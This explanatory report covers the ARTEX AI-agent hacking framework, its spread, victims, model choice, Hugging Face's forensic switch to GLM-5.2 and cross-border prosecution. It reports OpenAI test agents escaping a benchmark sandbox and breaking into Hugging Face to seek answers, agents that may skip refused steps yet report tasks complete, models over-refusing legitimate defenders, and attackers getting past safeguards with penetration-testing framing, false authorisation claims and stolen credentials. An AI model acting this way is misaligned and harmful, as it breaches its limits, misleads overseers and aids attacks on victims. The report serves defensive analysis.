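The developer removed the code from GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse, and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day, and by 24 November users had copied it there more than 6,900 times. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that the developer planned to continue ARTEX as a closed-source product. The FBI also mentions a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO. The Hacker News describes ARTEX-Pro as a renamed copy, so it is unclear whether the original developer sells it.

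Operators control each installation from a web page called the console, and many leave it visible to the whole internet. Lake (2026) reports 1,465 machines with a visible console in *ARTEX*, a post for the internet-scanning company Censys. The security company Intezer searched several months of scanning records and found far more.

| Source | Period | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake, for Censys | Early November | 1,465 | Machines with a visible console |
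| FBI, which Greig traces to Censys | Early November | Over 1,600 | Visible consoles |
| Intezer, in The Hacker News | Last week of data, to 24 November | About 4,200 | Consoles online that week |
| Intezer, in The Hacker News | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 | Every internet address that had shown a console |

The last figure is much higher than the others partly because installations come and go. Half of the consoles were reachable for eight days or less, and a console that moved to a new address was counted twice.

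These figures don't measure the number of attackers, because many consoles belong to researchers and professional testers, and the scans miss any console behind a firewall. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the installations in the Censys count ran alongside other malicious tools. That would be roughly 150 machines, but some may belong to professional testers, who use some of the same tools as criminals.

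About 90% of the consoles Intezer counted (7,596) first appeared after the withdrawal, but the withdrawal may not have caused the increase. Use was already growing quickly: fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared in August, so most of the 831 earlier ones must date from September and the first week of October. Publicity may also have attracted users, because the security company CrowdStrike published its report on ARTEX attacks in South Korea on 7 October, the day before the withdrawal. The withdrawal did not stop the spread, since a developer can't recall a program once it is published, as is also true of model weights.

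National rules do little to explain why ARTEX stayed available. Its developer is Chinese, but the popular English copy was on a site owned by Microsoft, an American company that has reported attacks made with ARTEX. Similar frameworks are also available. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable installations of one, PentAGI, and notes that another, HexStrike AI, can work with Claude Code.

### Known victims

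The best-documented attacks hit South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes servers linked to the campaign and confirms that the attacker took data. The FBI says about 67,000 people were affected. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the compromised systems included one bank's loan inquiry service for brokers and another's mobile work system for staff. Both systems fit the FBI's observation that ARTEX is particularly effective against secondary systems, which get less security attention than a company's main applications. CrowdStrike has not identified the attacker, but believes with moderate confidence that it was a Chinese speaker who wanted money.

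A second CrowdStrike investigation, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), concerns espionage by a China-linked group that the company calls Vapor Panda. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, and over 11 days in October a single ARTEX installation attacked targets in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike says the group gained deep access to the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, probably compromised a third, and got into an interior ministry in the Middle East. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from the attackers' server, which is strong evidence that the group used ARTEX. However, neither CrowdStrike's report nor the news coverage of it cites confirmation from a victim or a government.

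The attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, could have reached the most organisations. In its November alert, the FBI said a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", meaning separate accounts of organisations further down the supply chain. That wording doesn't establish how many of those accounts the attackers entered or took data from. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed the attack to Chinese state-backed hackers using ARTEX.

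The evidence on government victims in Europe and the United States is thinner. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that ARTEX was "reportedly" behind an October incident at the European Commission. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, summarises a New York Times story in which US officials said hackers tied to China were most likely behind several breaches of government networks. The breached networks included systems used by the CIA and the FBI, and probably the Agriculture Department. The Times reported that it was unclear how significant the breaches were.

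It can also be hard to tell an ARTEX attack from one made with a similar tool. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, describes ARTEX as an example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks (the notice uses "super intelligence" to mean AI). It lists traces that may distinguish ARTEX, such as its name appearing in files, because much of its other activity looks like that of similar tools. Investigators can be confident about which tool was used if they have the attacker's server, but may be guessing if they have only a victim's traffic records.

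Even so, security companies agree that such attacks grew quickly in the autumn. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), a post for the cloud security company Wiz, reported "explosive growth" in successful attacks over the three weeks before 23 November. Wiz had also linked nine disclosed incidents at AI developer platforms to the trend. Wiz and CrowdStrike both sell protection against these attacks, which is a reason to treat their language with some caution, but the FBI and British officials describe a similar increase.

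### The models attackers chose

The FBI based its finding about models on outside analysis of ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. It does not say how many installations the researchers examined or what share used each model, so "most prevalent" could mean 45% of twenty installations or 95% of several hundred. The FBI cites two sources for the finding and cites one of them again for the South Korean attacks, so that campaign may account for much of the evidence.

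The South Korean attacker combined a Chinese hacking framework, Chinese and American models, and an American coding tool in a single operation. They mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and supplemented it with GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code. The Korea Times adds that the attacker asked Claude about marketplaces for stolen Korean data, though the answer may have come from another company's model running through Claude Code.

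Vapor Panda also mixed models, running ARTEX with DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM", according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The second model could be American or Chinese. Greig and Martin don't say which models the attackers used against ConnectWise or the European Commission.

Researchers can usually find out which model an attacker chose only if the attacker makes a mistake. Vapor Panda's server, for example, intermittently exposed its files. The evidence probably leaves out more careful operators, who could choose differently. Someone who takes trouble to hide a server may also prefer to self-host a model.

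The operators' location could also explain part of the result, since operators in mainland China can reach DeepSeek far more easily than Claude or GPT. Of the consoles whose interface language Intezer could read, 80% were in Chinese and 19% in English. Interface language is an imperfect guide to who the operators are, because an English speaker could have installed the Chinese original.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 90% of Chinese-speaking users and 30% of the others choose a Chinese model. If Chinese speakers are 80% of all users, the overall share is:

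0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

Chinese models would then run on 78% of installations even though most users outside the Chinese-speaking group preferred other models. A breakdown of model choice by interface language would show whether this is happening, but none appears to have been published.

### Why the FBI's three reasons can't be separated

DeepSeek's Flash models are capable, cheap and permissive at the same time, so their popularity alone can't show which quality attracted attackers. The three also combine in the attacker's costs. Let *c* be the price of one attempt at a task, *p* the chance that the model agrees to try and *s* the chance that it succeeds if it tries. If attempts are independent and a refused attempt costs as much as any other, then:

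Average cost of one success = *c* ÷ (*p* × *s*)

UK AISI's comparison gives realistic prices of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The refusal and success rates below are invented for illustration. If Claude refuses half the tasks and succeeds at 80% of the rest, each success costs $31.25. If DeepSeek refuses none but succeeds at only 40%, each success costs $0.70. Without any safeguards, Claude would still cost about $15.63 per success, 22 times as much as DeepSeek. At those prices, an attacker with many easy targets would choose DeepSeek even if no model had safeguards.

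The calculation has limits. A model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, so retrying may not help. A low price also doesn't help if the cheap model can't do the task. And the delay from a refusal can matter more than the money spent on the attempt, because ARTEX runs with little supervision and a refused task may stay undone until someone notices.

Price matters more with ARTEX than with a chatbot because its agents make so many requests. In *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ*, an article about hackers' use of AI, Antipov (2026) reports a return of three useful certificates for 36 billion tokens. At the output prices given earlier, those tokens would cost about $125,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.8 million with Claude Fable 5. Both totals are overestimates because much of an agent's traffic is input, which is cheaper, but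 they show why a cost-conscious criminal would avoid the most expensive models.

The model probably only had to be capable enough for the job. According to Constantin, ARTEX typically tries exploits for known, unpatched flaws, which doesn't take the best model available. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also outscored Large 4 in Mistral's own cybersecurity chart. A model at that level can do the routine work, so an attacker gains little by paying for a better one.

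The evidence on safeguards is the hardest to interpret. The FBI's finding of a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing" covers only requests with that framing. DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused about half of the openly malicious requests in Mistral's test. ARTEX's users may seldom run into such refusals, because the tool was built for penetration testing and its requests probably carry that framing from the start.

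Whether an American model would refuse the same requests depends on the model. Anthropic's filter on Fable 5 is meant to block most penetration testing, however politely the user asks, but the older American models in Erdem's experiment accepted the same kind of story that the Chinese model did. Connecting ARTEX to several models in turn and running it against the same test network would answer much of this question. The published accounts of ARTEX describe attackers' choices, and none reports such a comparison.

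Stolen access might help show whether attackers choose DeepSeek for its low price or for other reasons. Greig reports that Amazon found China-linked groups using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models on a large scale, then using those credentials to pay for the search for more. Price doesn't matter to someone using stolen credentials. If the thieves still chose DeepSeek when they could use any model, its weak safeguards would explain the choice much better than its price, and the reverse would be true if they switched to Claude or GPT. Greig's account of Amazon's findings doesn't name the models.

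TeamT5 observed that hackers had not taken up Kimi K3, which is expensive. This is evidence that hackers needed a low price to adopt a model, at least among the groups TeamT5 follows, but it can't show that a low price was enough.

It is also unclear whether the attackers used DeepSeek's own service, another company's servers or their own computers. The FBI's finding shows which country the models came from, but the attackers may have been subject to another country's rules.

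### The British assessment

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin quotes its explanation that attackers have combined widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency named ARTEX as the framework getting the most attention and listed five others, adding that "different tools come and go".

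The two sources of models in that explanation suggest different motives. Attackers who use cheap open models avoid the American companies altogether. Those who pay illegal resellers often want closed American models, which come with safeguards, so weak safeguards are probably not their main reason. The NCSC doesn't say how common each route is.

The NCSC is calmer than the FBI about what the frameworks can do. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. The NCSC says the agents' tools give attackers nothing new and that none of the weaknesses they exploit are novel. These positions are compatible because, although an attack with ARTEX may use the same methods as before, one person can run more attacks, faster and for less money, and a beginner can attempt methods that used to require experience.

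The NCSC says standard security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. If most victims had left a known flaw unpatched or a password exposed, almost any competent model could have found a way in. Stricter refusals in one country would then have protected few of them. Fixing these weaknesses protects victims from every model, including those whose developers will never add safeguards.

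However, the agency can only assess the attacks it knows about, which are probably the clumsier ones. ARTEX is noisy because its agents try many things quickly and set off alarms. Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive cyber company Twenty, says this trades stealth and depth for speed. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may prioritize stealth, which would make its evidence a less reliable guide.

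Noise also helps only if someone responds in time. An intruder can gain privileged access in under three hours, so an overnight alarm is of limited use if the security team doesn't see it until morning. In its December notice, the FBI therefore recommends setting systems to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

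## Hugging Face: a defender refused by US models uses a Chinese one

Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also stop the people investigating an attack. In July 2026 Hugging Face asked leading US models to help it analyse a break-in. They refused much of the work, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own computers. The refusals clearly caused this switch, but nobody can show the same for the Zhuhai hacker or most users of ARTEX. Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself, though, and it probably mattered little that the model was Chinese.

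### The break-in and the refused requests

The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' refusals and run them without its usual filters to measure their full hacking ability. The agents escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers. Redwood Research, which helped investigate, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face.

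The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents had done it, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and wanted AI agents to work out what had happened. The models therefore had to read real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels used to control the compromised machines. Hugging Face first tried hosted frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

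The disclosure didn't name those models, but a longer technical report on 27 July did. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" but evidently did some of it. Hugging Face referred to "providers" in the plural, so it may have tried another company's models too, but neither account names an OpenAI model among those that refused.

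It is also unclear whether the models themselves refused or a filter stopped the requests. A filter probably stopped them in Fable's case, because Hugging Face ran into the safeguards about two weeks after Anthropic restored Fable 5 with its stricter classifier. Anthropic's current written rules allow security work on systems the user owns.

### What GLM-5.2 contributed

GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. The attacking agents had split up and encrypted many of their commands. In the technical report, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company credits open-weight models, "in particular" GLM-5.2, with deciphering most of them.

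Some news coverage overstated the Chinese model's role. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) says it helped stop the attack, and Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) says the company used it to detect the attack. Hugging Face attributes the detection to a separate AI system that sorts security alerts, and does not name the model behind that system. According to the technical report, investigators obtained the agents' logs during the operation to stop the intrusion, so GLM-5.2 mainly helped explain an attack that staff were already containing.

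The analysis also left some questions unresolved. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't distinguish scattered benchmark code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence.

Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Confidentiality would have been a good reason to self-host even if no model had refused, but it can't have been Hugging Face's main reason for switching, because the company tried the hosted models first.

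Hugging Face doesn't report trying an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b, so it's unclear whether the job required GLM-5.2 or whether any competent model without a host's filter would have worked.

### Why the two look alike

An incident responder who wants to remove a piece of malware and an attacker who wants to copy it may both ask how it stays on a machine after a restart. A model that sees only this dual-use request has to judge who is more likely to have sent it. In the language of probability:

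Odds of an attacker after reading = odds before reading × (chance an attacker would write this ÷ chance a defender would write this)

If attackers and defenders are equally likely to write the message, the fraction is 1 and the message doesn't help the model tell them apart. Suppose one in every 100 people who send such messages is an attacker. A filter that blocks all the messages turns away 99 defenders for each attacker it stops, while one that allows them all helps the attacker. A more intelligent model can't do better without other information.

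A statement such as "I am authorised to do this" is weak evidence of authorisation because anyone can type it. It can even make an honest user look more suspicious. To take invented figures, if 60% of attackers and 20% of defenders make that claim, it triples the odds that the sender is an attacker. The GTG-1002 operators told Claude that they worked for real security firms, so developers have reason to distrust such statements.

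### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem using 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where American student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests therefore had a legitimate purpose. The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet (which the researchers call safety-focused), OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3.

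| Conversations | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 6.6% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| User states that the work is authorised | 21.8% |
| No such statement | 11.6% |

The models therefore refused about 2.7 times as often when the attack-related words appeared. But they responded to more than keywords. A classifier that used the whole meaning of a prompt predicted refusals far better than one that used only the listed words and statements of authorisation.

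Refusal rates also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but no requests to analyse logs. Hugging Face was also analysing logs, but they were full of working attack code, which made its request look much more like malware analysis.

When users both used attack-related words and said they had permission, the models refused 50% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the published percentages imply that only about ten of the roughly 120 conversations containing those words also mentioned permission. However, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the researchers removed the statements of authorisation and kept the tasks the same. But Cisco Talos found that attackers who claimed permission usually got help. The two findings come from different models and settings, so claiming permission may help with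 one tool and hurt with another.

The 12.2% may not apply to current tools, because the models date from 2024, before Anthropic built its present filters for Fable. The figure also includes vague, unhelpful answers as well as outright denials. Every user was a defender, so the study can't show how many attackers the same refusals would have stopped. It also can't compare countries, since all three models are American, and the threefold difference between Claude and Llama is a difference between US companies.

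More recent evidence suggests the problem has continued. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, couldn't finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. SaferAI was requesting offensive work, so the result doesn't directly measure refusals of defenders, but it does show that Claude Opus 4.7 refused testers who had a lawful purpose.

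Refusals could do more harm as defenders automate their work. A person can rephrase a rejected question or do the job by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an AI agent may skip a step the model refuses and report the task as complete, leaving a system exposed.

### The dispute over open models

OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme and inviting other defenders to apply. When a reporter asked whether its safeguards were hindering security work, OpenAI referred them to the blog post announcing this. Anthropic, whose models had refused, did not immediately respond to the same reporter, according to AsiaOne. Anthropic's later Defense Access tier covers incident response and malware analysis, the help Hugging Face had needed, but there is no sign that this case prompted it.

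Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went much further, writing that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. He told Forlini that a company under attack can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or have its account flagged, and that attackers' agents have no such limits. Delangue has a commercial interest in this argument because his company's business depends on open models. His position also goes further than that of the company, which wrote in its disclosure that the incident is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

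Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks developers should not publish models with dangerous abilities. He called Delangue's claim that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more overstated. As The Next Web relays the argument, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

The hospital is a better test of Delangue's claim than Hugging Face. Hugging Face has AI engineers, powerful computers and staff who can rebuild a server quickly. A hospital may have to test a patch against medical equipment and wait until it can shut the system down. A more capable model could help the hospital find a flaw sooner but wouldn't shorten that wait, and an attacker with the same model can use the flaw at once.

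Papadatos's argument is strongest for abilities that no open model yet has. Fasano and colleagues report that, through Project Glasswing, defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. Once an open model can do the same task, though, refusing to help defenders with it protects very little. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London quoted by AsiaOne, calls the result an "asymmetric disadvantage" for defenders.

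Much of the disagreement comes from treating the ability to analyze attacks and the ability to create them as one capability. Hugging Face needed a model that could read and explain attack code, not one that could build new exploits against hardened software. GLM-5.2 was good enough for that, though it trailed the best US models at hacking. The case therefore supports letting hosted models do more forensic work and keeping an open model on hand that can do it too. It does little to show that developers should publish the weights of their strongest hacking models.

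### Verified access as an answer

Verified access addresses the underlying problem because it gives the provider information that a prompt can't. Anyone can claim to be an incident responder in one sentence, but passing an identity check or stealing a verified account takes much more effort. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst quoted by AsiaOne, favours this approach over removing the safeguards.

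The main weakness of these access programmes is that defenders have to apply before they need help. OpenAI's programme had been running since February, but Hugging Face joined only after the attack. The recorded attack lasted about 108 hours. Even if Anthropic met its two-day target for Defense Access, a company that applied in the first minute would have waited for nearly half of the attack.

Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident for heads of security, goes further: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Hugging Face also advises companies to have a model vetted and ready on their own machines. Four days after the disclosure, its staff published *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to doing so.

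Foreign defenders' access depends on which country they are in. A hospital in Milan can apply to both US companies, but one in Shanghai is excluded, however convincing its credentials. Even the Milan hospital takes a risk by depending on an American model, as the June export order showed.

Small defenders aren't formally excluded. Anthropic admits individuals, and OpenAI announced no minimum size when it invited defenders to apply. But a small organisation often hires an outside security firm, which needs separate approval from Anthropic to work for clients. Anthropic's data-retention condition is also awkward for an investigator whose evidence contains passwords or patient records.

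Self-hosting avoids the application and the data retention, but many small organisations can't afford the hardware or the staff. One commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a much smaller Qwen model would be enough, and another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four Sparks, which are small Nvidia computers. Neither offered test results. A small firm could also rent GLM-5.2 from a commercial host in its own country, but it would have to trust that host with its data and check in advance that the host's filters allow forensic work.

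Verified access is therefore a good main route for defenders who can enrol early, with an open model as a sensible backup. For defenders excluded by US companies, an open model may be the only route.

### Does lawful switching count as arbitrage?

Hugging Face was forum shopping when it tried hosted models, met refusals and moved to a model that complied. The term applies even though the purpose was lawful, because it refers only to how someone chooses a tool.

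However, "jurisdictional arbitrage" describes this case poorly. A private company's safeguard blocked the analysis, not American law. Hugging Face also did not place itself under Chinese law, since it ran the weights on its own infrastructure and sent nothing to Z.ai. It remained a New York company with the same legal duties. If an American developer had published an equally capable model, Hugging Face could have avoided the filters in the same way.

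Some defenders avoid newer safeguards by continuing to use older American models. A security practitioner named Krell told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of exploit code. He gave up some capability to get fewer refusals.

Another example might be closer to arbitrage. David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, wrote that Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Sacks was campaigning against limits on American models, and the story includes no independent confirmation. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so the code probably went to a hosted service, perhaps Moonshot's own. A defender who uses a Chinese company's servers comes under Chinese rules, including the company's duty to cooperate with intelligence agencies. Even then,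 the defender would be choosing the model because it does the work, despite the weaker protection of confidential code.

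## Investigating and prosecuting AI-assisted hacking across borders

Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in South Korea, China, Germany and the United States, whatever model the attacker uses. Police have difficulty getting evidence from companies in other countries and then taking the suspect into custody. Foreign police can eventually obtain records of an attacker's use of an American API, but usually only the Chinese authorities can obtain them for a Chinese API. If the attacker used a self-hosted model, its developer has no records of that use.

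### The South Korean bank attacks as a test case

The attacks on South Korean financial firms in late September and early October 2026 raised most of these problems at once. *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists* (Jhoo, 2026) reports data leaks at seven firms. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that at Shinhan Bank alone, the attacker exposed the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers. The attacker ran ARTEX, a Chinese AI security tool, mainly with a DeepSeek model. *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026) reports that they routed traffic through more than 20 addresses in over ten countries, including Germany, Japan and the United States.

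Nobody has proved where the attacker lives. If a Chinese citizen in Guangdong rented a server in Germany, ran ARTEX on it and paid for DeepSeek's own API, four governments would have power over different parts of the case.

| State | Whom it has power over | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The banks and Korean network operators | Logs, copies of the affected systems, testimony |
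| Germany | The company renting out the server | Customer details, a copy of the disk, a shutdown |
| United States | GitHub, and any US model company the attacker used | Account records and, with a warrant, prompts |
| China | The suspect, DeepSeek and ARTEX's developer | Arrest, account records, prompts, prosecution |

South Korea has jurisdiction over the crime because the damage happened there, but it can't enforce an order in the other three countries. It has to ask them for help, and it needs China's help most.

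### Preserving the logs

Police have to act quickly because companies routinely delete logs. Jhoo reports that Korean police began a preliminary inquiry on 1 October, the day the hacking reached the news, and secured log records soon afterwards. They opened a formal investigation on 6 October and later expanded the team from 28 people to 43, adding specialists in forensics and international cooperation. A new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, launched on 2 October, can demand the case at any time, so one team may send a request abroad and another receive the answer.

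The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, is the main instrument for preserving evidence abroad. Each member must be able to order a company to keep particular data for up to 90 days, and may allow renewals. Members must also help one another preserve data quickly, through 24-hour contact points. A preservation order stops the company from deleting the data while investigators go through the slower legal process for obtaining them.

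The convention had 82 parties in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Germany, the United States and Japan have joined, but China and Russia have not. South Korea was invited in 2023 but had not joined by October 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling Party Proposes Amendment to Criminal Procedure Act for Cybercrime Convention Accession* explains that the country's law lacked the required power to order data preservation. But Korean law already covered the convention's offences, according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime policies/strategies*. A separate bill, dated 13 July 2026 in Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Network Act including provisions on strengthening data preservation obligations*, would strengthen duties to keep data after a security incident.

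If South Korea was still outside the convention when the banks were attacked, its police had no treaty right to fast preservation in Germany. They did have a slower route through the Council of Europe's 1959 convention on mutual assistance in criminal matters, which South Korea joined in 2011 and Germany also belongs to. That treaty has no emergency procedure for computer data. Korean police could also ask a German host to keep the logs, but the host could refuse.

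Jhoo reports that the police also sought foreign help in blocking the servers used in the attacks. Blocking protects the remaining victims, but it also warns the operator, who may erase everything they still control. Police would do better to copy the servers' disks first if there is time.

### Obtaining account records

Police normally use mutual legal assistance to get the records themselves. Korean investigators would draft a request, their justice ministry would send it to its counterpart abroad, and a prosecutor there would check it against local law and usually ask a court for an order. The company would produce the records, which would then go back through the same offices. A Council of Europe committee found in 2014 that responses commonly took six months to two years. A US presidential review group reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to respond.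 Both figures are old, but the procedure has changed little.

If Korean police had asked an American model company on 6 October to preserve an account's records, US law would have required the company to keep them for 90 days and, on request, another 90, until early April 2027. If a request for the contents took ten months, it would not be answered until early August, four months after the company could delete the records unless it had agreed to keep them longer. Without a preservation request, a company that keeps traffic for 30 days could delete the last of it by early November.

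| Route | Who holds records | How Korean police could get them | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| US API | US model company | Voluntary disclosure of account details; mutual assistance for prompts | Delay, resellers and stolen accounts |
| Chinese API | Chinese model company | Request to the Chinese government | Beijing can refuse |
| Chinese model on a US host | US hosting company | Same as for a US API | The host may log less than a model developer does |
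| Self-hosted model | The operator, and perhaps whoever rents out the computers | Seize or copy the machine | Police must find it before the operator wipes it |

American law lets a US API provider voluntarily give a foreign government non-content records, such as a customer's name, payment details and connection times. It generally forbids sharing the content of communications without a US court order, and prompts probably count as content.

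Since the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American court can order a company to produce data it controls, even if the data are stored abroad. The Act also allows agreements that let a foreign government send US companies orders for data in serious criminal cases without going through a US court. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but South Korea does not appear to, so its police would still need mutual legal assistance to get the prompts.

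It would be faster for the FBI to open its own investigation, because it could then get a warrant in the United States and share leads with Korean police. The FBI has a reason to investigate, since Americans have also been victims of ARTEX.

The attacker in the bank case may have taken the greatest risk of being traced by using an American model, xAI's Grok. If they paid xAI directly, the company should have an account, a payment record and connection logs, which a US court could order it to produce. If they went through a reseller or a marketplace, investigators would have to start with that intermediary.

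DeepSeek's API records might well be better than an American company's, because DeepSeek must keep logs for six months and someone in Guangdong needs no proxy to reach it. But Chinese law forbids companies to give evidence or stored data to foreign police without government approval, so DeepSeek couldn't lawfully answer Korean investigators on its own.

South Korea and China have had a mutual assistance treaty since 2000, so Seoul can make the request formally. China can refuse a request it considers harmful to its sovereignty or security, and it may be slow to respond. Seoul also has some commercial leverage. In February 2025 its privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app, and the company changed its practices before the app returned two months later. That pressure worked in a privacy dispute over the company's own conduct, but using it to get records of one customer's crimes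 would be much harder, particularly if Beijing had refused permission to release them.

Foreign police may not learn that there is an account to ask about. Kang Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace because their developers do not report criminal misuse. The developers may be reporting it to Chinese police, but that doesn't help victims in other countries, such as a bank in Seoul.

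When attackers host the model themselves, its developer has nothing to hand over, and investigators may not know which model it was. Kang Lee describes an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents worked for four days and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that analysed the attackers' tool, could not determine which model it used, and police who don't know the model or where it ran have no company to approach.

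Self-hosting still leaves evidence. The operator's machine can hold the full record of an attack, including the prompts, the agents' work and the stolen files. If the operator rented the hardware, the rental company should also have a customer record. Unit 42 learned far more from the Zhuhai hacker's exposed folder than OpenAI disclosed about its side of that case.

### Identifying the operator

An account or address is only a lead. By 8 October, police had identified 28 internet addresses connected to the Korean attacks, but Lee Hyo-jin reports that most hid the attacker's real location.

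The best clue to the attacker's identity came from CrowdStrike. In a Claude Code session, someone had asked the tool to draft a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Maoming, Guangdong, who had studied at South China University of Technology. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) led with this description. But the user had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make them 19. The CV might describe the attacker, a friend or an invented person, since criminals invent identities to get jobs.

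To build a case, investigators would need independent records that point to the same person. For instance, the German host might have a record of a payment from a card that also paid for a DeepSeek account, and DeepSeek might have a phone number linked to that account. The Korean police can obtain the payment record with German help, but China controls access to the phone number, and a prosecutor might struggle without it.

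A court would also want to know how CrowdStrike got the session logs and whether anyone could have altered them. Private researchers can move faster than police, and CrowdStrike published its findings one day after the formal investigation opened. Its report is a good guide for investigators, but police would still want their own copy of the server.

### Arrest and extradition

Korean prosecutors can charge someone who is abroad, and the police can ask Interpol to circulate a notice requesting that person's arrest. Each country decides whether to act on the notice, so Chinese police don't have to arrest anyone because of it.

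China and South Korea have had an extradition treaty since 2002, but China's Extradition Law forbids handing over Chinese citizens. Many countries have similar rules. Germany's constitution, for example, allows the extradition of Germans only to other EU countries and international courts. The usual alternative is for the suspect's own country to prosecute.

China could prosecute the suspect without any new law because the suspect acted in China. Article 285 of its Criminal Law punishes breaking into computers to take data, with up to seven years in prison for especially serious cases. South Korea would have to send its evidence and accept a Chinese trial. Beijing has more reason to cooperate over an ordinary thief than over a group that works for the state, and CrowdStrike thinks the bank attacker wanted money.

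Bans on extraditing a country's own citizens don't protect suspects who travel abroad. In August 2025 Thailand extradited to South Korea a Chinese man accused of leading a group that hacked phone companies' websites and stole over 38 billion won. An indictment against someone in China can therefore be worth filing, even if it only makes foreign travel risky for them for a while.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

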